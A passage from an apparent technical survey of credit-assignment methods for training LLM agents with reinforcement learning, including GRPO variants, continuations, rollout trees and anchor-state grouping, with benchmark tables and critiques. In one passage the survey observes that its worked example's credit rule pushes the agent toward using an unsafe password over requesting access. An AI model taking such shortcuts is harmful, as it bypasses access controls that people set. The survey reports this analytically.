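The main experiment gives some reason to doubt this explanation. If training penalises tool calls, the most direct prediction is that tool use will fall, but it did not. Validation accuracy was also heading towards its peak during the first 200 batches, even though tool credit was negative in at least 104 of them (and in 404 of all 500). The imbalance later became five times larger, however, so it may cause harm only above some threshold.

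In theory, a negative sum of credit is also not enough to suppress tool calls. Suppose that after a failed call the agent has a 10% chance of success whether it retries or answers at once, and that the group's average reward is 0.5. Retries and immediate answers then both get an average credit of −0.4. This shared credit cancels in the expected on-policy gradient, so the probability of retrying doesn't change.

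Calling a tool may really have been worse than not calling one. It was worse before training, when instructing the models to use tools lowered their average accuracy from 21.0% to 5.5% for the 1.5B model and from 31.6% to 20.2% for the 3B model. An exact critic would have discouraged tool calls too. The problem would then be that the agent gives up on tools before it learns to use them well, which is a failure of exploration more than of credit assignment.

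The cancellation may also fail in small samples. If the agent nearly always retries, a batch may contain many retries and no immediate answers. Negative credit then makes retries less likely and everything else more likely, including malformed code. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Beyond variance reduction* that such effects can matter. They trained a policy to choose between three actions with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, with two baselines that gave the same expected gradient and the same variance. With the lower baseline, some runs settled on the second-best action. With the higher one, which makes credit negative more often, all 15 runs reached the best action. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise suggests that keeping a policy from committing early may matter more than reducing variance.

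Negative credit helped in the clearest experiment on this question. Spreading probability to other options is probably riskier for a language model, which chooses among many thousands of tokens, most of them bad, but this is a conjecture.

The cancellation also fails on old data. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that unprotected negative updates on rollouts from another policy push the current policy as far from those rollouts as possible, which eventually makes its output degenerate. Lowering the baseline counteracts this and, according to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), works like adding supervised training on the sampled data. Advantage Projection lowers the baseline for tool calls, so on old data it would partly have the same effect as Supervised Replay. But the mathematics experiments with TACA made only one pass over each batch, so old data is unlikely to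 explain much of the gain.

Advantage Projection rewards the decision to call a tool, even on fresh data. When the agent decides whether to call a tool, only the token that opens a call gets the added constant. Inside a call, every possible next token gets it, so its effect cancels on average. Rewarding the decision to call a tool could help an agent that gives up on tools too early, even if the negative sum had done no harm.

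The ablations can't separate these explanations. For the 1.5B model, removing Advantage Projection lowered accuracy by 2.97 points, removing Decision Contrast by 2.66 and removing Supervised Replay by 3.03. These losses add up to 8.66 points, almost twice the total gain of 4.61, so the components depend heavily on one another. Each variant had one training seed, and the results cover accuracy but not tool use or the sign of the tool credit. No run used Advantage Projection alone, and none used trajectory-mean weighting. Dr. GRPO, which scored 29.04%, can't replace these missing runs because it also weights all tokens equally. A more informative test would apply the shift only to the call's opening tokens in one run and only to the rest of the call in another.

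So the arithmetic of negative tool credit is correct, and TACA seems to be a useful method, but the evidence that negative credit caused the decline is weak.

### The echo trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, describe another kind of collapse, which they call the "echo trap". They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on three simple games: a choice between two slot machines, Sokoban, and Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses slippery ice. Performance improved at first and then collapsed. In the slot-machine game, the model initially gave varied reasons for choosing between machines named Dragon and Phoenix. After 150 updates, it repeated nearly the same sentence about picking Dragon, without giving a reason.

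With PPO on Frozen Lake, an early warning sign came around update 40, when the spread of rewards among rollouts of the same task dropped sharply. The average reward collapsed around update 90. Spikes in the size of the gradient usually marked the point after which the model did not recover. Wang and colleagues found that training only on the tasks with the most varied rewards helped. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% of tasks delayed collapse from update 100 to 140, and keeping the top half prevented it. Their stabilised method, StarPO-S, keeps only the top 25% of tasks, removes the penalty for moving away from the reference model and allows larger increases in a token's probability.

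An agent rewarded only for the outcome may get the same credit for lucky trial and error as for sound reasoning. In one Sokoban rollout, the agent misdescribed the board in its reasoning, solved the puzzle anyway and got a positive reward.

Uniform credit can't be the whole cause of the collapse, though. PPO also collapsed, despite its critic, and collapse occurred even in the slot-machine game, which has only one step and so no credit to divide. Training with a trajectory-mean loss collapsed too, so token-mean weighting isn't necessary for collapse. PPO's critic delayed collapse on the slot machines and Sokoban, but GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, possibly because random slips make the value of a state hard to learn.

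*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that applies however credit is divided. When a task's rollouts earn similar rewards, the task's gradient is weak, but the terms that keep the policy varied and close to its reference stay as strong as before. These terms don't depend on the task, so the model drifts towards reasoning that would fit any input. Filtering out groups of rollouts with similar rewards raised the average score on four tasks by 3.7 points with GRPO and 6.9 with PPO. The larger gain with PPO, which uses a critic, suggests that these groups are more of a problem than uniform credit.

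### Credit that leaks between tool calls and answers

Uniform credit does more obvious harm when a rollout earns separate rewards for different parts. In *SLCA-GRPO*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) study agents that call tools and then write a summary for the user. In one of their examples, the agent looks up an order's history instead of its status, but still tells the customer correctly that the parcel is out for delivery. In another, it retrieves the right refund policy and then misreports it. If GRPO adds the tool-call and summary rewards together, a good summary can reinforce a bad tool call, and a bad summary can penalise a good tool call.

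SLCA-GRPO compares tool rewards within each group, and separately does the same for summary rewards. It applies the tool reward only to the tokens before the summary, and the summary reward only to the summary. Leaving the tool reward out of the summary's credit should not introduce bias, because that reward is already determined when the summary begins. But tool calls can affect the summary reward, since better information can lead to a better summary, so leaving that reward out of their credit does introduce bias. Zhan and colleagues accept this bias to reduce noise, assuming that the tool reward is informative enough.

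With a 7B model and three training runs per method, success on held-out tasks from the training distribution rose from 76.6% with GRPO to 79.1%. On τ²-Bench, where agents serve simulated customers, it rose from 31.9% to 41.0%. An 8B model gained 10.0 points on τ²-Bench, but a 3B model gained only 1.1. The τ²-Bench results are more convincing because "success" on the held-out tasks means a high score on the same measure that rewards tool calls in training. The main comparison changes both the normalisation and the routing of rewards, so it doesn't show how much the leak itself contributed.

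### Where uniform credit has been enough

Plain GRPO often works reasonably well in these papers. In the *RAGEN* experiments, a 3B model started with fairly high rewards on WebShop and improved quickly with both GRPO and PPO. In *RAGEN-2*, the best scores reached during training averaged 67.5% for GRPO and 67.6% for PPO across the four tasks. However, these averages don't show whether performance later collapsed, and one of the four tasks has only a single step.

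Even multi-turn GRPO, which collapsed in the TACA experiments, did better on an easier training set, where it brought the 3B model to 39.9%, compared with 36.4% for GRPO without tools. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised the 7B model's success on held-out tasks from 72.1% after supervised training to 76.6%. But on a function-calling benchmark with unfamiliar tools, the 8B model scored lower after GRPO (67.0%) than after supervised training alone (68.5%).

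Uniform credit seems to work best when the agent already succeeds fairly often, rewards vary within each group, and a single reward covers the whole task. It can fail even on short tasks, since the collapses above happened in rollouts of at most eight steps.

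## Can extra rollouts from the middle of a task measure a step's value?

Averaging the rewards of whole rollouts estimates only the value of the starting state. To measure the value of a later state without a critic, one can put the agent back into that state, let it finish the task several times, and average the rewards. Each of these attempts is called a *continuation*.

VinePPO, a 2024 method for mathematical reasoning, uses continuations in place of PPO's critic. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as branching at the boundaries between reasoning steps, so it does not branch at every token. The procedure has four parts:

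1. The current policy produces an ordinary rollout, which passes through states s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. From each intermediate state, the same policy samples K continuations to the end of the task.
3. The average of their outcome rewards is the estimated value, V̂(sₜ).
4. The advantage of each reasoning step is the change in estimated value across it, plus any reward on the way: Âₜ = rₜ + V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ).

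This is the temporal-difference residual from the first section, with measured values instead of predicted ones. The estimates are unbiased because the continuations come from the current policy. With enough continuations, the estimate for each step in the data-access example would approach the step's true advantage.

Continuations can also reveal a critic's errors. The average of 256 continuations has a standard error of at most 0.03, so a critic's prediction that differs from that average by 0.2 is almost certainly wrong.

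### How many continuations are enough?

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average over K continuations from a state with value V has a standard error of √(V(1 − V)/K). For nine continuations and a value of 0.5, that is 0.17. The estimated advantage of a step is the difference between two such averages, so its standard error is larger. In the example, the value falls from 0.7 to 0.5 when the agent requests access, so the true advantage of the request is −0.2. With nine continuations from each state, the estimated advantage has a standard error of 0.23. The estimate is zero in 13% of cases and positive in another 13%, so the request looks harmless or helpful about a quarter of the time.

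Reducing the standard error to half the size of this effect takes 46 continuations from each state. In a task with 100 equally important steps, where the typical advantage is at most 0.05, reducing it to half the advantage takes about 800.

These errors average out over many updates, as does the noise in uniform credit, so the two methods should be compared at the same number of generated steps. In the example, uniform credit does better. Nine continuations from each of the states before and after step 2 reduce the variance of that step's update from 0.17 to 0.04, but they take 27 steps to generate, as many as nine more rollouts. Ten ordinary rollouts with uniform credit would reduce the variance to 0.017. The two methods perform about equally if a large group of rollouts shares the continuations from the state before step 2, but rollouts of long tasks rarely pass through the same states.

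This calculation counts only generated steps. Continuations need no gradient computation, so they are more worthwhile when generation takes little compute compared with training. They are also more useful when concentrated on the decisions that matter.

### Why agents make continuations harder

In mathematics, the text so far is the whole state, so restarting from the middle is trivial. An agent also changes files, web pages or databases, so continuing from step 30 requires either a saved copy of the environment or a way to rebuild it. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) notes that software engineering, unlike mathematics, requires replaying earlier actions to reconstruct the state.

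Restoring states takes time even when it saves tokens. Jung and colleagues tested a tree-based method on ALFWorld that generated fewer tokens per update than GRPO (153,000 compared with 237,000), but each update took longer (7.2 minutes compared with 3.4). They attribute the extra time to creating branches one after another and restoring environments.

In a random environment, replaying the same actions may lead to a different state, and the change in value from one step to the next reflects luck as well as the action taken. In the earlier example of a reviewer who refuses requests at random, comparing continuations from before and after a refusal would attribute the whole drop in value to the request, including the part due to luck. To remove the luck, each continuation would have to start by making the same request and getting a new reply from the reviewer.

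The computation required also grows quickly with task length. If continuations start from every step, each covers half the task on average. For the 64-round software tasks mentioned earlier, running nine continuations from each step would add as many steps as 288 full rollouts for every rollout in the training batch. Continuations that use paid services also cost money. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, kept their web experiments small partly because real search interfaces were expensive.

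### Trees of rollouts with a shared beginning

VinePPO uses its continuations only for measurement, while tree-shaped sampling also trains on them and so makes better use of the same text. In Ji and colleagues' Tree-GRPO, the agent first completes M independent rollouts of a task, then writes a new ending from each of N random steps in each rollout. With M = N = 2, this produces six rollouts while generating about as much text as four full ones, because four of the six reuse half of an earlier rollout on average.

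Each rollout still gets a single advantage, the sum of its reward normalised within its tree and its reward normalised across all rollouts of the task. Steps nevertheless get different credit, as with the shared openings that Sullivan and Koller analysed. The within-tree advantages sum to zero (before any length weighting), so the opening steps that all rollouts in a tree share get credit only from the comparison with other trees. After a branching point, each branch gets credit for its own outcomes.

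Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions that require several searches and compared the two kinds of sampling at equal budgets of tokens and tool calls. The table gives average accuracy on four test sets, with the best tree shape at each budget.

| Budget per question, in full rollouts | Independent rollouts | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| 8 | 31.4% | 36.4% |
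| 16 | 33.9% | 37.3% |

The gap is largest at a budget of two, where agents trained on independent rollouts barely learned to search repeatedly. At a budget of four, tree sampling with an ordinary group average reached 33.8%. So about 2 of the 5 points came from the larger number of rollouts, and the other 3 from the comparison within trees. Training with that comparison alone collapsed when each tree had only three rollouts, but not when it had seven. At a budget of four, the gain was 1.4 points for a 7B model and 3.5 points for a 14B model.

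When Ji and colleagues branched at random tokens instead of between steps, accuracy fell to 22.2%, well below ordinary GRPO. The tasks allowed at most three tool calls, so the results are weak evidence about trees that span dozens of steps.

Adding branches can lower performance, because rollouts that share a beginning explore less. At a budget of 16, four trees with five branches each reached 37.3%, while two trees with eleven branches each reached 35.3%. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) reports a similar pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 software issues. Its method scores states at regular intervals and branches only from the most promising ones. It resolved the most issues with two branches from each of two states. Expanding four states lowered the share resolved to 26.6%, and making three branches from each of two states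 lowered it to 25.8%.

A tree can also provide an explicit value for each step. *TreePS-RAG* (2026), a method for search agents, estimates a step's value as the average outcome of all rollouts that descend from it. The sampling error depends on the number of these rollouts. If the true value is 0.5 and there are only two rollouts, the standard error is 0.35, which is larger than most effects worth measuring.

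Wang, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *RTMC*, build a tree without sampling extra branches. They run eight ordinary rollouts and use hand-written summaries of which files the agent had viewed or edited, and what its tests returned, to look for states that several rollouts reached. RTMC is a way of reusing recurring states, the subject of the next section. *Back to the Definition* (2026) argues that RTMC's estimates are equivalent to those of GiGPO, a method covered in that section.

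On SWE-bench Verified, RTMC resolved 52.2% of issues, compared with 49.0% for GRPO and 50.4% for GRPO with the same small step rewards. The last difference is nine issues out of 500, and it is doubtful that the tree explains it. Most states occurred in only one rollout, where the estimated advantage would be zero. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues blend each state's value with the group's success rate, giving the latter a weight of two visits. For a state with one visit and return G, the advantage becomes

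G − (G + 2 × group success rate)/3 = ⅔ × (G − group success rate)

Apart from discounting and the step rewards, that gives every step the same credit, at two-thirds strength. Without the blending, the score fell to 49.7%, lower than the score for GRPO with step rewards.

### Continuations for selected decisions

If only a few steps decide the outcome, measuring every step is wasteful. Methods differ in how they find the important ones. *ASCT* (2026) describes BPO, which branches where the policy is most uncertain. *CARL* (2025) rewards only actions taken in states estimated to be critical to the outcome.

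Jung and colleagues use another language model to choose. Their method, PROVER, starts from ordinary GRPO with groups of eight rollouts and adds three stages for groups with one, two or three successes:

- *Propose.* A judge model (GPT-5.4-mini by default) reads the shortest successful rollout and can search the failed ones. It picks a segment of one to four steps that seems to avoid a recurring mistake.
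- *Verify.* The system restores the states just before and just after the segment, and the current policy samples eight continuations from each.
- *Credit.* If the success rate is higher after the segment than before it, the difference is added to the GRPO advantage of the segment's tokens. Otherwise nothing changes.

Jung and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models on ALFWorld, WebShop and SearchQA, a question-answering environment with a search tool. They also adapted two versions of an earlier method, Segment Policy Optimization (SPO), which measures values at fixed points. The table gives average scores over the three environments.

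| Method | Segments measured | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | none | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with PROVER's number of rollouts | none | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| SPO-chain | fixed thirds of successful rollouts | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| SPO-tree | branches at fixed intervals | 42.4% | 60.4% |
| PROVER with random selection | one random segment | not reported | 59.7% |
| PROVER | one segment chosen by the judge | 59.4% | 64.4% |

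The second row compares the methods at equal numbers of rollouts, and PROVER scores 4.6 to 5.8 points higher than GRPO. Extra rollouts didn't help GRPO, which is hard to reconcile with the calculation above, where they were the best use of the budget. Gradient noise may not have been what limited GRPO in these experiments.

The random-selection row suggests that continuations alone don't explain PROVER's success either. With the same measurements on random segments, the 4B model did no better than with GRPO. The gain depended on the judge's choice of segments, which brings in knowledge from a stronger outside model. CriticSearch turns the same outside model's verdicts directly into credit, without continuations. It achieved about half of PROVER's gain with the 4B model, reaching 62.3%, but reached only 54.3% with the 2B model. A run that gave the judge's chosen segment a fixed bonus, without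 measuring it, would show how much the continuations contribute, but Jung and colleagues do not report one. Their error bars come from repeated evaluation runs, so they don't capture differences between training runs.

PROVER's overhead is moderate. With the 4B model, it generated 2.4% more tokens than GRPO on ALFWorld and 16.8% more on SearchQA. Each update took 10% longer on ALFWorld and 62% longer on SearchQA, and the judge cost between 4 and 11 cents per update. The matched budget does not include the judge's cost.

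Value estimates from eight continuations per state are still noisy, and keeping only positive differences turns some of that noise into bias. For a segment that has no effect, in a state with a value of 0.5, the measured difference is positive 40% of the time and the average bonus is about 0.10. Jung and colleagues acknowledge this bias. PROVER also never lowers a step's credit, so a harmful step in a successful rollout keeps its positive GRPO advantage.

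### Continuations with a cheaper policy

*ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up continuations by having a different policy play them. Its 4B model needs 3 to 6 seconds for a single step, and a game of 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle with randomly placed tiles, can last hundreds of steps. A policy that picks random moves can finish more than 1,000 games in under 3 seconds. The paper's "Monte-Carlo Critic" averages the returns of such random games. One version uses these averages to compare several actions from the same state, and another mixes them with a learned critic's predictions.

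Random play is fast, but it measures a state's value if the agent acts at random from then on. A move that a competent agent could exploit may therefore look worthless. More samples reduce the noise in this estimate but not the bias.

The effect of sample size fits this concern. In 2048, where rewards are frequent, 10 random games per state did worse than using only the immediate reward, while 100 and 1,000 did better. In Sokoban, where random play rarely solves the puzzle, 10 games did better than 100 or 1,000. Larger samples may have made the training follow more closely how actions rank under random play. This is likelier than Yu and colleagues' suggestion that averaging over many failures dilutes the rare successes, because averaging doesn't change the expected difference between two actions, and their method rescales the differences anyway.

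Results were mixed on game variants that the model had not trained on. Without prior supervised training, adding the Monte-Carlo Critic to step-level PPO raised the score on a version of 2048 with different tile values from 1,913 to 2,229. After supervised training, it lowered the score on the same version from 6,249 to 5,818. Yu and colleagues report no comparison at equal compute. The approach depends on random actions sometimes earning a reward. They do in 2048, but random edits to a code base would almost never fix a bug, so nearly every state would get a value of zero.

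## Can rollouts that pass through the same state serve as each other's baseline?

To compare different choices in one state using continuations, the system has to restore that state. A batch of ordinary rollouts often contains such comparisons already. Eight attempts at one WebShop task may all reach the same page of search results and then open different products. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, call a state that recurs like this an *anchor state*. Their method, GiGPO, uses anchor states to give each step its own credit, without a critic or extra rollouts.

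### How GiGPO computes credit

1. The policy attempts a task N times from the same starting state.
2. For each step t, the algorithm computes the discounted return Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …
3. A hash table groups all steps with exactly the same state, whether they come from different rollouts or from repeated visits in one rollout.
4. The step advantage Aˢ is the step's return minus the mean return of its anchor group, divided either by the group's standard deviation or by 1.
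5. The final credit is A = Aᴱ + ωAˢ, where Aᴱ is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole trajectory and ω is 1.

The table applies this to the data-access example, with γ = 1 and no division by the standard deviation. In rollouts A and B, the agent used the password and succeeded. In C and D, it requested access, and only C succeeded. The last row is a preview of the methods described below.

| Credit | Step 2, A and B | Step 2, C | Step 2, D | Step 3, A and B | Step 3, C | Step 3, D |
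|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True advantage | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Trajectory term | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Anchor term | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| GiGPO (sum) | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | +0.25 | +0.75 | −1.25 |
| Difference in average values | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

Every rollout passes through the state before step 2, so that state's anchor group is the whole group and the anchor term equals the trajectory term. The request in rollout C still gets positive credit. Anchor grouping helps at step 3, where it compares C only with D, which reached the same state.

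Without discounting or division by the standard deviation, GiGPO's trajectory advantage and anchor advantage add up to 2 × (R − b), where b is the average of their two baselines. GiGPO is then an ordinary policy gradient with a better baseline and twice the step size.

Anchor baselines are not fully valid, however. As with GRPO's group mean, including the step's own return shrinks the anchor term, which becomes zero when the group contains only that step. When a rollout visits a state twice, the return from the second visit also depends on what the agent did on the first, so the baseline for the first action depends on that action.

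Discounting gives more credit to actions that lead to success sooner. In an example from Feng and colleagues' paper, a WebShop agent opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. Another rollout moves to the next page of results and fails. If the purchase comes one step after opening the right product and γ = 0.95, the returns are 0.86 for opening the wrong product, 0.95 for opening the right one and 0 for moving to the next page. The resulting credits are +0.25, +0.35 and −0.60. This order is sensible, but opening the wrong product still gets positive credit because the agent recovered.

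The discount also provides a gradient when all rollouts succeed, which plain GRPO doesn't. Dividing by the standard deviation can make the resulting preference for fewer steps very strong. If a group contains only the returns 0.86 and 0.95, they become −1 and +1, so two wasted steps count as much as the difference between success and failure.

### How large is the gain?

Feng and colleagues trained 1.5B and 7B Qwen2.5 models with groups of eight rollouts and three random seeds. On ALFWorld, the success rate rose from 72.8% with GRPO to 86.7% with GiGPO for the 1.5B model, and from 77.6% to 90.8% for the 7B model. On WebShop, GiGPO improved on GRPO by 8.2 points for the 1.5B model and 6.7 points for the 7B model. Leaving out GiGPO's division by the standard deviation made little difference on ALFWorld and added 2.4 points on WebShop for both models. The next section covers the same experiments'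 results for PPO with a critic.

Three later papers report their own runs of both methods: *GAGPO* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) and *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Each cell below gives the success rate with GRPO and then with GiGPO.

| Runs by | Model | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.8% → 86.7% | 56.8% → 65.0% |
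| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.3% → 88.1% | 66.4% → 62.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.9% → 90.9% | 71.4% → 73.8% |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% → 90.8% | 66.1% → 72.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2% → 88.8% | 66.8% → 73.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% → 94.3% | 75.0% → 78.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.1% → 71.1% | 38.8% → 64.6% |
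| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 77.6% → 88.0% | 70.4% → 78.3% |

The ALFWorld gain replicates well. It is between 10 and 18 points in seven of the eight comparisons, although the smallest Qwen3 model gained nothing. The WebShop results are much less consistent, with one loss of 4 points and one gain of 26.

GRPO's score on WebShop with the 1.5B model ranges from 56.8% to 71.4% across the three papers. That spread is larger than most of the improvements reported in this area, so each comparison below uses runs from a single paper. Setups also differ between papers; for example, Cheng and colleagues' ALFWorld prompt adds the agent's location and what it is holding.

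The papers disagree about whether GiGPO needs the trajectory term. Feng and colleagues found that removing either term lowered performance substantially. Cheng and colleagues found that removing the trajectory term barely changed the results on ALFWorld (90.9% to 91.4%) or WebShop (73.8% to 73.2%), but lowered success on a visual version of Sokoban from 76.9% to 62.5%. Since both terms estimate the same advantage, the trajectory term should matter most in tasks where many states occur only once. That may explain the drop on Sokoban, but it doesn't explain why the papers disagree on ALFWorld.

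On WebShop, resampling groups whose rollouts all earned the same reward improved results about as much as step-level credit did. DAPO, which resamples these groups and also loosens PPO's clipping, reached 66.1% with the 1.5B model in Feng and colleagues' experiments. Combining DAPO's techniques with GiGPO raised this to 75.0%.

GiGPO's grouping and step advantage calculations took 0.54 seconds per update, or 0.15% of the time taken by everything else (about 363 seconds). The paper incorrectly gives this as "0.002%", apparently because it reports a fraction as a percentage.

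### How often do states recur?

Throughout Feng and colleagues' training run on ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of anchor groups contained only one step. Recurrence looks even more common if we count steps instead of groups. Zhu and colleagues found that after 60 updates, only 7.0% of GiGPO's steps were in a state seen only once, and after 120 updates, 4.7% were.

Much of this recurrence comes from agents returning to the same state within a rollout. In Zhu and colleagues' count, about half of the steps belonged to groups of 16 or more, which is impossible with eight rollouts unless some of them revisit the state. *Back to the Definition* counts distinct trajectories and finds that up to 60% of GiGPO's steps get reward information from only one. Comparing visits within one rollout shows which came closer to the end, but not whether another choice would have succeeded.

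Very large groups become rarer as the agent improves. After 10 updates, about 22% of groups in Feng and colleagues' run had at least ten members. By update 140, when the agent succeeded more than 80% of the time, most groups had six to eight members, or roughly one visit per rollout.

### Averaging downstream outcomes first

At step 2 of the example, GiGPO's credit is noisy because each rollout's return depends on whether its own step 3 succeeded. The same four rollouts are enough to remove this noise. The rollouts that reach the state before step 2 have an average outcome of 0.75, and those that reach the state after the request have an average of 0.5. Crediting the request with the difference gives it −0.25 in both C and D, as in the last row of the table.

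This is the temporal-difference residual from the first section, with group averages in place of a critic. Every rollout now pushes the policy towards the unsafe password, even rollout C, which succeeded without it.

Zhu and colleagues' method, GAGPO, estimates the value of each state as the mean discounted return of all visits to it. It then applies generalized advantage estimation with λ = 0.8 and drops the trajectory term. In the example, with γ = 1, this λ reintroduces much of the noise. The request's advantage is −0.25 + 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.15 in rollout C and −0.65 in D.

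Some of that noise seems worth accepting. With the 1.5B model on ALFWorld, GAGPO reached 93.5%, compared with 85.8% at λ = 0 and 87.1% for a version that used full returns. A higher λ relies less on state values, which are unreliable when averaged over only a few visits. On WebShop, GAGPO reached 78.1%, compared with 66.4% for GRPO and 62.5% for GiGPO. With the 7B model, it beat GiGPO by 6.8 points on ALFWorld and 4.2 on WebShop.

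Better credit assignment accounts for only part of this gain. GAGPO also computes one probability ratio for each whole response, whereas GRPO computes one per token. Without that change, GAGPO's ALFWorld score fell to 89.6%, only 1.5 points above GiGPO. Removing the discount by setting γ to 1 had a larger effect, reducing the score to 82.7%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this drop to noise from distant outcomes. Another explanation is that wasted steps don't reduce the return without a discount, so the method no longer prefers faster solutions. Either way, nearly half of GAGPO's lead over GRPO depends on discounting, which GRPO's trajectory reward lacks. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Zhu and colleagues report results for GRPO with a discounted reward, which would be a fairer comparison.

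Zhu and colleagues also report that GAGPO produces fewer extreme advantages. After 120 updates, 17.2% of its advantages were larger than 1 in absolute value, compared with 43.1% for GiGPO. This is weak evidence that GAGPO's advantages are less noisy, because GiGPO adds two normalised terms and so produces larger advantages by construction.

### Values and distances on a graph

GRAFT, the method in *Back to the Definition*, joins the rollouts of a task into a graph, with states as nodes and actions as edges. It computes the value of each state backwards from the final outcomes. A state's value is the discounted average of the values of the states that followed it, weighted by how often each transition occurred.

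GRAFT can use more information than GAGPO's average. Suppose one rollout reaches a common state through a state that no other rollout visited, and half of the rollouts that pass through the common state succeed. GAGPO values the unusual state at that one rollout's return, which is 1 or 0 before discounting. GRAFT values it at about 0.5. The share of steps whose learning signal comes from only one trajectory falls from up to 60% with GiGPO to 20% with GRAFT.

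The paper proves that credit from value differences has no error in a deterministic environment if the values are exact. A second theorem covers estimated values but assumes their error is small compared with the noise in the returns. Both results therefore restate the earlier trade-off, that relying on predicted values helps when the predictions are good.

GRAFT's main comparison takes its results for other methods from earlier papers. The more useful comparison is on Qwen3-4B, for which the paper reran GiGPO. GRAFT's success rate was 95.3% on ALFWorld and 82.8% on WebShop, compared with 82.0% and 70.6% for GiGPO. The paper gives no error bars for these runs.

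Normalisation had a surprisingly large effect. A simpler version of GRAFT with the 1.5B model scored 96.1% on ALFWorld when it divided each state's advantages by their standard deviation, but 71.3% when it used the raw value differences. Raw differences are often small, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model may have outweighed them. If so, the lower score was due more to the size of the updates than to which steps received credit.

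Cheng and colleagues build a similar graph for their method, GraphGPO, but measure each state's shortest observed distance to success. An action gets more credit the closer it brings the agent to the goal, even if that distance was observed in a different rollout. Early in training on ALFWorld, they classified 22.0% of steps in failed rollouts as progress and 65.3% of steps in successful rollouts as no progress.

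Two states can be the same distance from success but differ in value. In the data-access example, success is one query away after either the password or the request, because rollout C succeeded from there. GraphGPO's graph-based term therefore gives both choices zero credit, although one leads to success 90% of the time and the other 50%. In a random environment, one lucky success can make a poor route look short. Cheng and colleagues prove that their step rewards have zero variance for a given transition, but the proof treats the graph as fixed, and a new batch of rollouts would produce a different graph.

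In matched runs, GraphGPO beat GiGPO by 1.8 points on ALFWorld and 4.8 on WebShop with the 1.5B model, and by 1.0 and 1.9 points with the 7B model. The three seeds vary only the testing, so differences this small could come from variation between training runs. On the Qwen3 models, GRAFT beat GraphGPO in all four comparisons, by 1.6 to 9.4 points, which gives some support for averaging outcomes rather than measuring the shortest route.

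### When the same observation hides different situations

Exact matching can group steps that have the same observation but different underlying states. In an ALFWorld transcript from Feng and colleagues' paper, the agent must heat an egg and put it on a countertop. At step 4, it arrives at countertop 1 without an egg and sensibly decides to look on countertop 2. At step 10, it is back at countertop 1 with the heated egg, one action from success, and the observation is word for word the same as at step 4.

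If matching used only this text, and no other rollout produced it, the two steps would form an anchor group. Their discounted returns are 0.74 and 1, so the sensible decision at step 4 would get an anchor credit of −0.13, or −1 after dividing by the standard deviation. The trajectory term is only +0.58 in a group where six of eight rollouts succeed, so the total would be negative.

*Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with HGPO. The agents in these experiments see only a short memory of recent steps, so two steps are fully comparable if both the current state and the remembered history match. Groups of fully comparable steps are rare and small. For each step, HGPO therefore computes one advantage among all steps with the same current state, another among those that also share the previous state, and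 so on up to the full memory. It then averages them with weights proportional to (k + 1)^α, where k is the number of earlier states that match. With a memory of two steps and α = 1, the weights are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for k = 0, 1 and 2.

He and colleagues found that GiGPO's advantages differ noticeably from those computed in fully matched groups, and GRPO's differ more. They call this difference bias, but it doesn't necessarily bias the policy update, because a baseline that mixes different histories is still valid if it doesn't depend on the action. Mixing histories from separate rollouts therefore mostly adds noise. The egg example is worse because both visits belong to the same rollout. Mixing is also more harmful for GAGPO and GRAFT because they use the average value of the next state as part of the credit.

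HGPO's theoretical analysis underestimates the variance because it adds up the variances of the different advantages as if they were uncorrelated, although they all contain the same return and come from overlapping groups. After correcting for this, HGPO's variance is still at most that of fully matched groups, but the lower bound no longer holds.

Wang and colleagues compared HGPO with GiGPO and got mixed results. With Qwen3-4B, HGPO scored 3.9 points higher than GiGPO on ALFWorld and 1.9 points lower on WebShop. With Qwen3-1.7B, the two were nearly equal on ALFWorld, but HGPO scored 43.4% on WebShop, compared with GiGPO's 64.6%.

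### When a group is too noisy to trust

Returns are also more informative about the actions in some anchor groups than in others. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, two WebShop rollouts correctly click the requested flavour, "three meat", on the same product page. One rollout finishes in 8 steps, while the other visits more pages and finishes in 23. GiGPO gives the same correct click +3.33 in the first rollout and −1.51 in the second.

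Their method, AdaStep, gives the anchor term a separate weight in each state:

w(s) = variance of Q(s, a) across actions / total variance of the return from s

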